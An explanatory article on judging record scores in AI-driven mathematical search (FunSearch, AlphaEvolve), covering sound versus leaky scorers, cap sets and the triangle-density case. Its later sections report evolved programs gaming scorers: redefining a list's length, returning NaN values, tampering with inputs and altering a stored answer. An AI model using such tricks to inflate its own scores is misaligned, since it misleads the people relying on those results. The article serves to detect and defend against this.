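# Telling scorer loopholes from genuine discoveries in automated mathematical search

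## How automated search scores mathematical objects

Automated mathematical search uses computers to look for mathematical objects with extreme properties, such as a dense packing of spheres or a large set of points with no three on a line. One part of the system proposes objects, and a fixed program called the scorer gives each one a number. In recent systems, a large language model proposes objects by writing programs that build them. The two best-known systems of this kind, Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), have both beaten records set by mathematicians.

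A record score may mean that the program has found a better object, or that it has found a loophole, a gap between what the mathematicians wanted to know and what the scorer measures. A candidate that exploits a loophole scores well without answering the question, which AI safety researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, so anyone who uses such a system has to be able to tell loopholes from better objects.

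### One object proves one bound

Many open problems are about how large or small some quantity can be. The kissing number problem, for example, is to find the greatest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The exact number in 11 dimensions is unknown. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports an arrangement of 593 spheres, which proves that the number is at least 593 but doesn't show whether 594 would fit.

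Let X be the set of objects that meet a problem's conditions, f(x) the quantity of interest, and V the largest value that f takes on X (strictly, its supremum). A construction, meaning one specific object x in X, proves that V ≥ f(x). An upper bound, V ≤ c, is a claim about every object in X, including those that no search has visited.

Four coins of diameter 1/2 fit in a square tray with sides of length 1, one in each corner, and that arrangement proves that the maximum is at least 4. Showing that it is at most 4 takes an argument. Every coin's centre must lie at least 1/4 from each wall, so all the centres lie in an inner square of side 1/2. If the inner square is divided into four squares of side 1/4, each has a diagonal of about 0.354, so two centres in the same small square would be less than 1/2 apart and their coins would overlap. Each small square therefore holds at most one centre,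 so the tray holds at most four coins.

When the goal is a minimum, an object gives an upper bound instead. One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to find the largest constant C for which a certain inequality holds for every non-negative function. Any single function gives an upper bound on C, because the inequality has to hold for that function. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the earlier bounds as 1.28 and 1.50992. AlphaEvolve found a function that lowered the upper bound to 1.5053, but no function could have raised the lower bound. Most of the 67 problems in the paper amounted to finding bounds of this kind, and in many cases AlphaEvolve could improve only one of the two bounds.

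One object sometimes settles more than this. A counterexample refutes a conjecture outright. Terence Tao mentions another exception in his blog post on the 67 problems (2025): some problems have a "dual" problem, and an object for the dual supplies the missing bound. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan describe a third route, "lifting", in *AI as a research partner* (2025). They worked on MAX-4-CUT, the task of splitting a network's nodes into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Earlier researchers had built a proof framework that turns any suitable small network, a "gadget", into a theorem about all networks. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, and the framework turned it into a proof that approximating the best split to within a factor of 0.987 is NP-hard (in effect, out of reach of any efficient algorithm). The previous figure was 0.9883. The framework had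 already been proved, so only the gadget needed checking.

Outside such cases, the other bound needs a proof, and other systems search for proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had agents write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

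### The evolutionary loop

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs that produce objects, instead of searching for the objects directly. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), for problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. They chose programs because good objects tend to have structure, which code can express briefly. One set they found has more than 200,000 vectors, and the program that generates it is a few lines long.

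The loop runs as follows.

1. The user writes the scorer and a starting program. The starting program can be trivial. In FunSearch it is often a skeleton that adds points one at a time in order of priority, with a priority function that at first treats every point alike.
2. The system takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt. FunSearch uses two, in order of score, followed by the empty header of a third.
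3. The language model writes a new version. FunSearch's model fills in the third function. AlphaEvolve's models usually return edits, each pairing a passage of existing code with its replacement.
4. The system runs the new program and the scorer rates what comes out. FunSearch discards any program that overruns its time or memory limit or returns an invalid object.
5. The remaining programs go into the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

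The score matters most when the system chooses which programs to show the model next. FunSearch groups programs with identical results and picks group i with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the group's score and T is a setting that falls as the population grows, until a periodic reset. A low T concentrates the choice on the top scorers. FunSearch also keeps several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island.

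The procedure selects programs by score alone, apart from a preference for shorter programs and, in a tie, older ones. A program that gets its score from a scoring mistake is therefore as eligible for the next prompt as one that gets it from a better object. Its code then becomes a model for later programs, and the island resets can copy it into populations where no program had exploited the mistake.

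FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from Codey, a code-writing model, and evolved a single short function at a time. Its best-known result was a record cap set, a set of points with no three in a line. Its larger successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours evaluating one candidate, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues' *AlphaEvolve* (2025). They tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems in May 2025, and it matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. For the 67 problems of the November 2025 paper, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports 23 small improvements and 36 ties, which leaves 8 where AlphaEvolve fell short. By May 2026 Google was offering the system to cloud customers, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).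 Independent programmers had already built open versions such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and many more people now write scorers than built these tools.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

Calling a language model is slow and scoring a packing is fast, so a system that asks the model for one packing at a time wastes most of its computing power. AlphaEvolve's search mode avoids this by evolving programs that search for constructions. Each program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time budget, 100 seconds in one example and 1,000 in another, and tries to improve on it. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds. One call to the model can start a search through millions of constructions, and the final record often comes from a sequence of programs, with early ones making large gains and later ones making fine adjustments.

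Automated search produces procedures that are hard to read, but this is less of a problem because anyone can examine the resulting object without knowing how the search reached it. However, if the scorer wrongly gives high scores to only a rare kind of object, a fast search through millions of objects is much more likely to find one than a person trying a few by hand.

In generalizer mode, one program has to produce a construction for any problem size n. The scorer runs it at a range of sizes and combines the results. For a problem about sets of points over finite fields, Georgiev and colleagues tested each program on many large primes and averaged the normalised sizes of the sets. Researchers hope the program will find a pattern that holds for every n. This happened on the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AlphaEvolve found the optimal arrangement of tiles.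 As Tao points out, though, it could not prove that the arrangement was optimal.

A search-mode score applies to one object, which a second checker can examine. A generalizer-mode score covers only the sizes that the scorer tried, while the claim of interest is usually about all sizes.

### From the question to the scorer

A score is only indirectly related to the question mathematicians want to answer. This intended question may include conditions they never wrote down. The formal statement represents it as an exact condition or quantity, and the scorer is the program that computes or approximates that quantity.

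The coin tray example can go wrong at both joins. Suppose the intended question is how many coins fit in the tray, and somebody formalises it as placing as many points as possible, representing the coins' centres, in a square of side 1, with every two points at least 1/2 apart. This statement prevents the coins from overlapping but doesn't require them to stay inside the tray. A three-by-three grid of points satisfies it, so the search reports 9, even though eight of the nine coins hang over the edge. A perfect check against the formal statement would accept this answer.

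If the programmer saves time by comparing each point only with the next one in the list, a list of 1,000 entries that alternates between two opposite corners will pass and score 1,000. Longer lists score higher, so the scorer has no upper limit, whereas the answer to the question is 4 and the answer to the statement is 9.

People often begin a search without a settled formal statement of the problem. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment needed a problem description in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluation function, and an AI assistant drafted all three from the user's prompt. In the team's internal tests, neither the user's first description nor the assistant's draft was reliably correct. Users expected this and revised the set-up after seeing what the search did. The description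 goes into the model's prompt and can influence what the model proposes, but programs are selected by the evaluation function. If a condition appears only in the description, a program that violates it can still score well and be selected.

Replacing the scorer with a proof checker ensures only that the proof is valid for the formal statement. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that a valid proof of an encoded or weakened statement does not by itself settle the intended conjecture.

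### Sound and leaky scorers

The join between statement and scorer has an exact standard. Let S(x) be the score that the scorer gives to x. For a maximisation problem, the scorer is sound if

S(x) ≤ f(x) for every x in X, and S(x) = −∞ for every x outside X.

The condition requires that a valid object score at most its true value and that an invalid object get no credit. Then S(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ V for every valid x, so any finite score is a true lower bound on V, however the object was produced. For a minimisation problem, the inequalities are reversed and invalid objects score +∞. A scorer that fails the condition is leaky. The scorer that compares neighbouring list entries is leaky because it gives 1,000 to an object outside X.

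A sound scorer may undervalue an object but must never overvalue one. A scorer that rejects everything is therefore sound, though useless. Approximation is acceptable as long as it never inflates an object's value. Many problems in analysis range over infinitely many possible functions, but a computer can handle only finite descriptions. Restricting the search to functions with, say, 1,000 steps preserves soundness, because the search may miss the best function but every function it scores is a genuine one. Testing a condition such as "never negative" at only 1,000 sample points can break soundness, since a function can dip below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues list this kind of shortcut as a source of leaks. Tao's remedy is to use exact or interval arithmetic and assume the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain.

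People running a search also have a reason to want a scorer that gives some credit to invalid objects. A strict scorer gives almost-valid objects the same −∞ as nonsense, so the search can't use the score to move toward valid ones. One participant in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, who was trying to reduce the number of planes needed for a task, asked for partial scores, so that 5.1 would mean six planes that were nearly five. Such a score may well guide the search better, but it doesn't prove that five planes are enough. It is therefore sensible to guide the search with one scorer and base claims only on a separate, strict one. Nagda and colleagues did something close to this. After AlphaEvolve sped up the checking of gadgets 10,000-fold, they still ran the final gadgets through the original brute-force check.

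A sound scorer also does nothing for the first join. If it implements the coin-centre statement perfectly, it will certify 9.

### Possible verdicts on a surprising score

There are five possible verdicts on why a score beats the best known value. The table applies them to the coin problem, extended to trays of other sizes.

| Verdict | Coin-tray version |
| --- | --- |
| Fault in the scorer | 1,000 points, from a list that alternates between two corners |
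| Fault in the statement | 9 points, with coins hanging over the edge |
| Correct, but not an answer to the question | A program that beats the usual packing on every tray size tested, when the question was about all sizes |
| Correct, but already known | A valid record packing that turns out to be in an older paper |
| Discovery | A valid packing that answers the question and improves on everything published |

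The problem statement can also give the wrong number to beat. If the literature misreports the best value, a correct object can seem to break a record, or a correct answer can seem to fail.

The fourth verdict is common enough to need its own check. *From Solvers to Research* describes a project that classed 13 Erdős problems as addressed. Five had seemingly new solutions, and the project had found existing solutions to the other eight in the literature. Checking a proof by machine does not show that the result is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which another system then formalised in Lean. One of the problems, number 397, had already appeared on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

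## Scoring by exact check, as FunSearch did with cap sets

A record is easiest to judge when anyone can check the object completely, using only whole numbers. The object then contains all the data needed to confirm its score. Cap sets, the subject of FunSearch's best-known result, can be checked this way.

### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of n entries that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero. Addition is entry by entry and modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0 and 4 as 1. If the vectors are points on a grid, three different vectors add up to zero exactly when they lie on a line, where a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side.

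In two dimensions there are nine vectors. Take (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), which form four triples:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

No sum is (0,0), so this is a cap set of size 4. The set would stop being a cap set if (2,2) were added, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. Each of the other four vectors would also complete a line with two vectors in the set, as (0,2) does with (0,0) and (0,1).

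The check takes little computation even for large sets. Any two distinct vectors x and y form a line with exactly one other vector, −(x + y), so a checker can go through the pairs and look up whether that vector is in the set. For 512 vectors, that takes 130,816 lookups. Finding a large cap set is much harder. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space in eight dimensions at around 3^1,600, and mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to dimension 6.

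### What FunSearch evolved

For cap sets, FunSearch evolved only the priority function inside a fixed skeleton. The skeleton computes every vector's priority in advance, then repeatedly adds the available vector with the highest priority to the set. After each addition, it permanently rules out any vector that would complete a line with the new vector and an earlier member. The score is the size of the set when no vectors are left.

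The starting function gave every vector priority 0, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. In two dimensions this produces the four vectors in the example. In eight dimensions it produces the 2^8 = 256 vectors that contain no 2, so the search started from a score of 256.

With this design, a bad priority function gives a small cap set instead of an invalid one. The evaluator discards programs that fail in other ways. According to the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the evaluator ran each cap set program in a sandbox (an isolated environment), limited to 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. It also rejected any function that called one of its ancestors.

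### 512 vectors in eight dimensions

The largest cap set previously known in eight dimensions had 496 vectors, and FunSearch found one with 512. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. A single successful run is enough to prove that a cap set of that size exists, though the success rate would be poor if the claim were about how reliably FunSearch works.

The team then looked at the vectors in the order the skeleton had added them. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four non-zero entries each, and the last 128 had five. There are 256 vectors without zeros, so the program had chosen half of them, and the team wanted to know which half.

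The researchers noticed in the code that a vector's priority depended heavily on whether certain pairs of positions, such as the second and the last, held the same entry. Among vectors with no zeros, the cap set contains exactly those in which at least two of the three pairs match. They found similar rules for the rest and wrote a short explicit description of all 512 vectors that needs neither the priority function nor the skeleton. This description closely resembles the construction of the Hill cap, the optimal 112-vector cap set in six dimensions.

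### From one cap set to a growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension than about their size in dimension 8. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the capacity C is the supremum of c_n^(1/n), so the largest cap sets have roughly C^n vectors when n is large.

A single cap set A in dimension n proves that C ≥ |A|^(1/n). Joining k members of A end to end in every possible way gives |A|^k vectors in dimension nk. Three of these vectors add up to zero only if they do so in every block, and three members of A add up to zero only if they are all the same, so the joined vectors also form a cap set. The nk-th root of its size is |A|^(1/n) for every k.

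By this measure, the new record in dimension 8 does not improve on earlier results. The 512-vector set gives a growth rate of 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, which is lower than both the 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196 from the much older Hill cap and the best lower bound at the time, 2.2180.

To bound the capacity C, the team searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set of type (n, w) consists of vectors with n entries from 0, 1 and 2, of which exactly w are non-zero. No two vectors have their non-zero entries in exactly the same positions. For any three vectors, there must also be a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. These conditions are finite, so a program can check them exactly. An earlier theorem then turns the set into a bound on C.

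| Type (n, w) | Vectors found | Most possible | Search limited to symmetric sets? | Bound on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 7) | 792 | 792 | No | 2.2184 |
| (15, 10) | 3,003 | 3,003 | Yes | 2.219486 |
| (21, 15) | 43,596 | 54,264 | Yes | 2.2200 |
| (24, 17) | 237,984 | 346,104 | Yes | 2.2202 |

*The cap set constant*, an online table of bounds, listed 2.2202 as the best lower bound in June 2026. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the capacity is still far from settled.

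### How the team found the symmetry

Most of the improvement came after the researchers read a program. The priority function behind the (12, 7) set distinguished positions only by their remainders when divided by 4, and it compared entries only if their positions were a multiple of 4 apart. It therefore treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group left the priority unchanged.

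To make the pattern easier to see, the team evolved the function further with a score that also subtracted a millionth of a point for each high-priority vector the skeleton left out. There are 3^12 = 531,441 vectors of length 12, so the deductions always totaled less than one point, and a smaller set could never outscore a larger one. The new score could therefore favor readable programs without reducing the size of the set.

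A symmetric priority function does not guarantee a symmetric set, because the skeleton may skip vectors that symmetry requires. The team checked the set itself and found it symmetric. They then guessed that large symmetric sets exist at other sizes, and rewrote the skeleton so that it could build only symmetric sets.

This cut the number of candidates to rank from 3^24, or about 282 billion vectors, to at most 7^8, or about 5.8 million combinations of patterns. A vector with 24 entries splits into eight groups of three, and up to rotation only seven patterns are usable in each group. A short theorem in the supplement guarantees that expanding the chosen patterns gives a valid admissible set. This saves a great deal of checking, since 237,984 vectors form more than two quadrillion triples.

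The score alone could not have revealed the symmetry, because a set of 792 vectors without it would have scored the same. Fewer than 1% of the full (12, 7) sets are symmetric, yet three of the five runs found a full set, and all three sets were symmetric. The researchers read the code and found a new property to test, which led to a prediction about sizes they had not searched. The prediction held, raising the gain over the old bound from 0.0004 to 0.0022.

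Both the search and the researchers contributed to this result. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that the language model did not produce the successful programs straight away. The researchers themselves made the step from a remainder in the code to a conjecture about admissible sets.

### Bin packing, where the score proves less

FunSearch's other main result, on online bin packing, supports a weaker kind of claim. In this problem, items arrive one at a time, and a program must place each in a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. FunSearch evolved a function that ranks the bins for each new item. One standard rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room for the item.

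On benchmark lists of 1,000 items, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more. With 100,000 items drawn from a Weibull distribution, a common model for job sizes, best fit used 3.79% more and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more.

Anyone can rerun the rule and recount the bins, so these scores are exact too. But the first pair of figures covers only 20 lists and the second only one, while a user wants to know how the rule will do on future lists. No finite number of good results proves that it will do well on the next one.

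FunSearch evolved the first rule on lists of 120 items, and its lead over best fit grew on longer lists, which is some evidence that the rules generalise. But all of those lists had items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. The evolved rules generally put an item in a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving gaps of 18 or 19 that no item could fill. If items of size 10 arrived, those gaps could be filled, and the rules would lose much of their advantage.

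In the Weibull experiments, the researchers evolved rules on lists of 5,000 items and tested them on longer ones. They also excluded any function that explicitly used the number of bins, because it could have overfitted to the training size. The cap set search needed no such exclusion, because a set that depends on some quirk of dimension 8 is still a valid cap set in dimension 8.

A single list of items can show how badly a packing rule may perform. If the rule uses 15 bins for a list that fits in 10, its worst case is at least 50% above the optimum. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) used FunSearch to evolve programs that generate hard inputs for existing heuristics, including ones for bin packing. Like a cap set, an input found this way is a proof that can be checked directly.

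### Did any program cheat?

The FunSearch paper and its supplement describe no loophole in the cap set experiments. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built a new version of FunSearch for working mathematicians, also describe none in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025). They think the method is most useful in "hard-soft" settings, where the evolved program can be imprecise because a rigorous evaluator checks it. Their best cap set in eight dimensions had 448 vectors, so they had no surprising record to explain.

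FunSearch did find loopholes at some point, though. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, includes recollections from Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's creators. Some evolved programs tampered with their inputs or with shared variables. Others returned types of value that the scoring code wasn't written to handle, or triggered its edge cases. One program altered the stored correct answer that the scorer used for comparison. Novikov does not say which problems the programs were meant to solve, but the last case can't have come from the cap set search, which has no stored answer.

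The cap set scorer could in principle be tampered with, because its final step counts the vectors that the skeleton returns without testing them again. The scorer is sound as long as the priority function only returns a number, but a function that changed the skeleton's working data could get credit for an invalid set.

The 512-vector cap set can be trusted because anyone can repeat the 130,816 look-ups on the list of vectors with a separate program that never executes the evolved code. An invalid list would fail that check even if tampering had raised its original score.

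### Points without an isosceles triangle

AlphaEvolve produced a similar result in 2025. The task is to choose as many points as possible from an n by n grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Flat triangles count too, so three evenly spaced points on a line are not allowed.

Rounding errors can't affect this check, because two distances are equal exactly when their squares are equal, and squared distances between grid points are whole numbers. The checker takes each point in turn, computes the squared distance to every other point and looks for a repeat. For 112 points, it computes 12,432 squared distances.

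*PatternBoost* (2024) reports that about three months of specialised searches on the 64 by 64 grid reached 108 points. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on good examples. It proposed new arrangements for a simple search to improve, and within a few days they had 110 points. They suspected that 112 was possible because doubling the side of the grid often doubles the best number of points, which is 28 for side 16 and 56 for side 32. They found dozens more arrangements of 110 points but none of 112.

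Ellenberg and colleagues reached only 96 with FunSearch, but they learned from its programs that the evolved priority functions almost always favoured points near the edge of the grid. This helps because points that are far apart have a wider range of possible distances, so two distances are less likely to coincide. The researchers say they had not thought of this before they saw the output.

Georgiev and colleagues used the PatternBoost arrangements to write hints for AlphaEvolve's prompt. They suggested that most points should lie near the edge and that the best arrangement was probably close to four-fold symmetric, with axes that might miss the exact centre. After a few days AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 112 points. On the 100 by 100 grid it raised the record from 160 to 164, which the researchers don't believe is the maximum.

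A certificate sometimes has to include more than the set itself. *A Salem-Spencer-Type Construction for Large Subsets of Integer Grids* (2026) deals with isosceles right triangles. An AlphaEvolve-assisted search produced 281 points that serve as building blocks for larger sets, and the proof requires them in a particular order. The paper therefore prints an ordered list, with a digital fingerprint that readers can use to confirm they have the same one. A finite computer check proves that the list has the required property.

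### What an exact check leaves undecided

Like the 593 touching spheres, the 512 vectors give only a lower bound. Failed searches are weak evidence that nothing larger exists, since 136 of FunSearch's 140 runs missed the 512-vector set, which is known to exist. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* notes that the FunSearch paper does not address whether the system can survey all possible priority functions.

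The way a researcher sets up the search can greatly affect the size of the set it finds. On the 32 by 32 grid, the largest set without an isosceles triangle has 56 points. When Ellenberg and colleagues had a program add points in order of priority, one run produced a set of 46. They also had a program start from the full grid and remove points, and one example ended with 8. Both counts were correct, but they were well below the maximum.

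The check also doesn't show whether the result is new. Ellenberg and colleagues warn that any model trained after FunSearch's publication may have seen the record-breaking program, so a later system that produces 512 vectors may be repeating it.

An exact check tests only the condition that the programmer wrote down. Suppose a programmer working on the grid problem leaves out flat triangles, perhaps because three points on a line don't look like a triangle. The scorer will then accept evenly spaced points on a line, and it may report more than 112 points on the 64 by 64 grid. That result would be a record for a different problem, even though the scorer compared every distance exactly.

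## First checks on a surprising score

When a score beats the best known value, a researcher can rule out many false records before reading any code. The quickest check is to compare the score with proved limits, since a score beyond one must be wrong. If the score passes, the researcher looks at the object, as a picture or a list of numbers. The researcher can then check whether the program produced an object at all or got its score by interfering with the scorer.

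### A score better than the proved optimum

Georgiev and colleagues got an impossible score on a problem that mathematicians had already solved. The problem is to find, for each edge density, the lowest triangle density that a very large graph (a network of nodes and edges) can have. Edge density is the fraction of pairs of nodes that are joined by an edge. Triangle density is the fraction of triples of nodes in which all three pairs are joined.

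The minimum triangle density is zero up to an edge density of 1/2, because a graph with two groups of nodes and edges only between the groups has no triangles. At 2/3, the minimum is 2/9, or about 0.222, reached with three equal groups, every possible edge between groups and none inside them. Between these edge densities, two equal large groups and a smaller one give the minimum. For an edge density of 7/12, the groups contain 45.12%, 45.12% and 9.76% of the nodes. A triangle needs one node from each group, so the triangle density is 6 × 0.4512² × 0.0976 ≈ 0.119. Alexander Razborov determined the minimum for every edge density in 2008, after decades of partial results. *The exact minimum number of triangles in graphs* (Liu, Pikhurko and Staden, 2017) covers that history.

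AlphaEvolve's task was to rediscover the whole curve of minimum densities. Each program returned 100 lists of numbers, and the scorer treated each list as a compressed description of a very large graph. For each graph, it computed the two densities and plotted them as a point. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area under the lines. A smaller area meant a better score. To make the task harder, the researchers didn't tell AlphaEvolve what problem it was solving.

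The area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve. No collection of graphs can achieve that, so the researchers knew their scorer was at fault.

The cause was the shape of the curve. Liu and colleagues explain that it bulges upward between the edge densities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so a straight line between two of these points runs underneath it. The line from 0 at 1/2 to 0.222 at 2/3 passes through 0.111 at 7/12, where the true minimum is about 0.119. No graph matches the middle of the line, even though real graphs exist at both ends. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

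### The repaired scorer

The researchers replaced the scorer's original straight lines with a horizontal line to the left of each point. They could justify these new lines because deleting edges from a graph never creates a triangle, so the edge density can be lowered without raising the triangle density.

Adding an edge to a graph with n nodes creates at most n − 2 triangles. Raising the edge density by d takes d·n(n − 1)/2 new edges, which create at most d·n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triangles. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples of nodes, so the triangle density rises by at most 3d. The scorer therefore draws a line of slope 3 to the right of each point.

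If C(ρ) is the lowest possible triangle density at edge density ρ, the two facts together say that

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ) whenever ρ ≤ ρ′.

At each edge density, the scorer uses the lowest of the lines. Every line is a true upper bound on C, so the curve formed by the lowest lines is too, and the area under it can't be smaller than the area under Razborov's curve. This makes the scorer sound for a minimisation problem, but also pessimistic. If a program supplies only the graphs at 1/2 and 2/3, the scorer takes the smaller of 0.25 and 0.222 as its bound at 7/12, and 0.222 is almost twice the true value.

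A program can improve that bound by supplying a graph with edge density 7/12. The table gives the area between edge densities 1/2 and 2/3 under each rule, and the area under the true curve is 0.0194.

| Best graphs supplied at | Area with straight lines | Area with horizontal and slope-3 lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.0185 | 0.0288 |
| 1/2, 7/12 and 2/3 | 0.0192 | 0.0243 |

With straight lines, supplying the best possible graph at 7/12 worsens the score, so selection favours programs that omit it. The same graph improves the score when the new lines are used, and AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve after this repair.

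Comparing the score with a proved limit exposed the error here only because the limit was exact. Béla Bollobás had proved a weaker lower bound in the 1970s, which consists of exactly those straight lines between the points at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Genuine graphs never fall below this bound, and because it is convex, neither does any straight line between their points. If it had been the best bound known, the false score would not have contradicted it.

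### When no proved limit exists

For most open problems, nobody knows the best possible score, but a crude upper bound may take only a few lines to prove. A common test for systems like AlphaEvolve is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum is about 2.636. The circles' total area is at most 1, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is therefore at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.877. This bound rules out a score of 3 but not a score of 2.7, which would need a closer look.

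Sometimes the limit on a score is only conjectured. A score beyond that limit can't be dismissed, because a genuine counterexample would also produce one. It is still suspicious, because Tao reports in *math discovery at scale* that, for well-known open conjectures, AlphaEvolve generally found the conjectured best objects and never a counterexample that beat them.

The researcher can also test the scorer by running the same search on a case with a known answer, such as the tray that holds four coins, and checking whether it reports five. Another test is to change something that should make no difference to the score. Bérczi (2026) built this test into the scorer in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*. In problems where the labels on the nodes or rows carry no meaning, the scorer typically relabelled each test case at random several times and counted the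 worst or nearly the worst result, so a program that had adapted to one particular labelling gained little.

This kind of test would have exposed the straight-line scorer even if nobody had known the exact curve. An extra genuine graph adds information, so it should never weaken the bound, but in the table, when the program supplies one, the area rises from 0.0185 to 0.0192.

Some researchers set a score ceiling from experience. In one task in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a language model wrote programs for cloud scheduling. The researchers read some of the results and found that some programs exploited the evaluator. Genuine programs scored up to about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, so they discarded everything above 0.015. This is a reasonable way to clean a data set, but it would also discard a real breakthrough. In a search for records, such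 a ceiling is better used to decide which candidates to examine first.

### How mathematicians read curves and pictures

Bäuerle and colleagues describe how mathematicians judge results in practice. Their team at Google DeepMind spent nine months developing an interface for AlphaEvolve with in-house experts. The study's 11 participants were faculty members and senior researchers from universities in the US and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, they could use the system freely on problems they chose and talk to its developers in a shared channel.

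The team interviewed participants after three or four weeks of use. Two researchers independently sorted the interviews and messages into recurring themes, using experiment logs as background. This is good evidence about how people work with the system, but the team doesn't report how many experiments hit a loophole. The researchers were also evaluating their own interface, and participants had no strict computing limits, so they could restart a flawed experiment more freely than most academics could.

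Participants checked the score chart several times on the first day and then about once a day or less. Most charts rise quickly and then level off. A flat line suggested that something had broken, and very small steps might be only luck or rounding error. Some participants knew which value would be interesting and watched the curve to see whether it was likely to reach that value.

A chart like this can show that an experiment has stalled, but it can't distinguish a loophole from a discovery, because both raise the score. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

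The evolved programs could be over 1,000 lines long, so participants mostly judged results by looking at the objects and pictures of them. A picture would expose both false records in the coin tray, the one with eight of nine coins hanging over the edge and the one with 1,000 coins in two piles. Tao describes a real case in *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. The resulting distances were too close for the scorer to distinguish, but a person looking at a plot would see far fewer corners than the program reported.

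Pictures can mislead too. In this interface, the AI assistant that drafted the scorer could also write the code that drew the picture, so one misunderstanding could affect both. If the picture showed only the centres of the coins, as dots, the nine-coin answer would look fine. An overlap of a billionth of a coin's width would also be too small to see.

In the study's timeline, one participant began with short runs, changed the set-up in response, and only then ran experiments for days. Bérczi, whose paper the study cites among its participants' results, worked similarly, using about ten runs per problem. Several shorter runs were essential for closing loopholes. Bérczi also spotted mistakes and dead ends by reading AlphaEvolve's AI-written summary of each run, which condensed more than 5,000 candidates.

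Every repair to the scorer changes what the experiment measures. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), also by Bérczi, explains in detail that the meaning of an evolved function depends on the test cases, penalties, tie-breakers and stopping rule. Scores from before and after a repair are therefore not comparable, and any earlier record needs to be rescored.

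### Programs that act on the scorer

One participant in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues reported that a program had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." These programs are written in Python, which lets a program define its own kind of list with its own length function. Python runs that function when the scorer checks the list's length, so a program can return a list of ten points whose length function always gives 1,000.

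AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scorer, but this program exploited it without doing so. The scorer ran the program's code to get the length and accepted the result without checking it.

The in-house experts had also seen programs get high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. Python's "not a number" value can cause this because checking whether it is larger or smaller than any number gives "false". Suppose the coin scorer rejects a list if any two centres are less than 1/2 apart. A list of 1,000 coins at "not a number" positions will pass, because none of the distances counts as less than 1/2. The list will fail if the scorer instead requires every distance to be at least 1/2.

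A researcher can catch false records like these by saving the output as plain numbers and then checking it separately, without running the evolved code, as in the check for the 512-vector cap set. *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026) used AlphaEvolve for its searches and independently verified every computer-generated example and certificate it contains.

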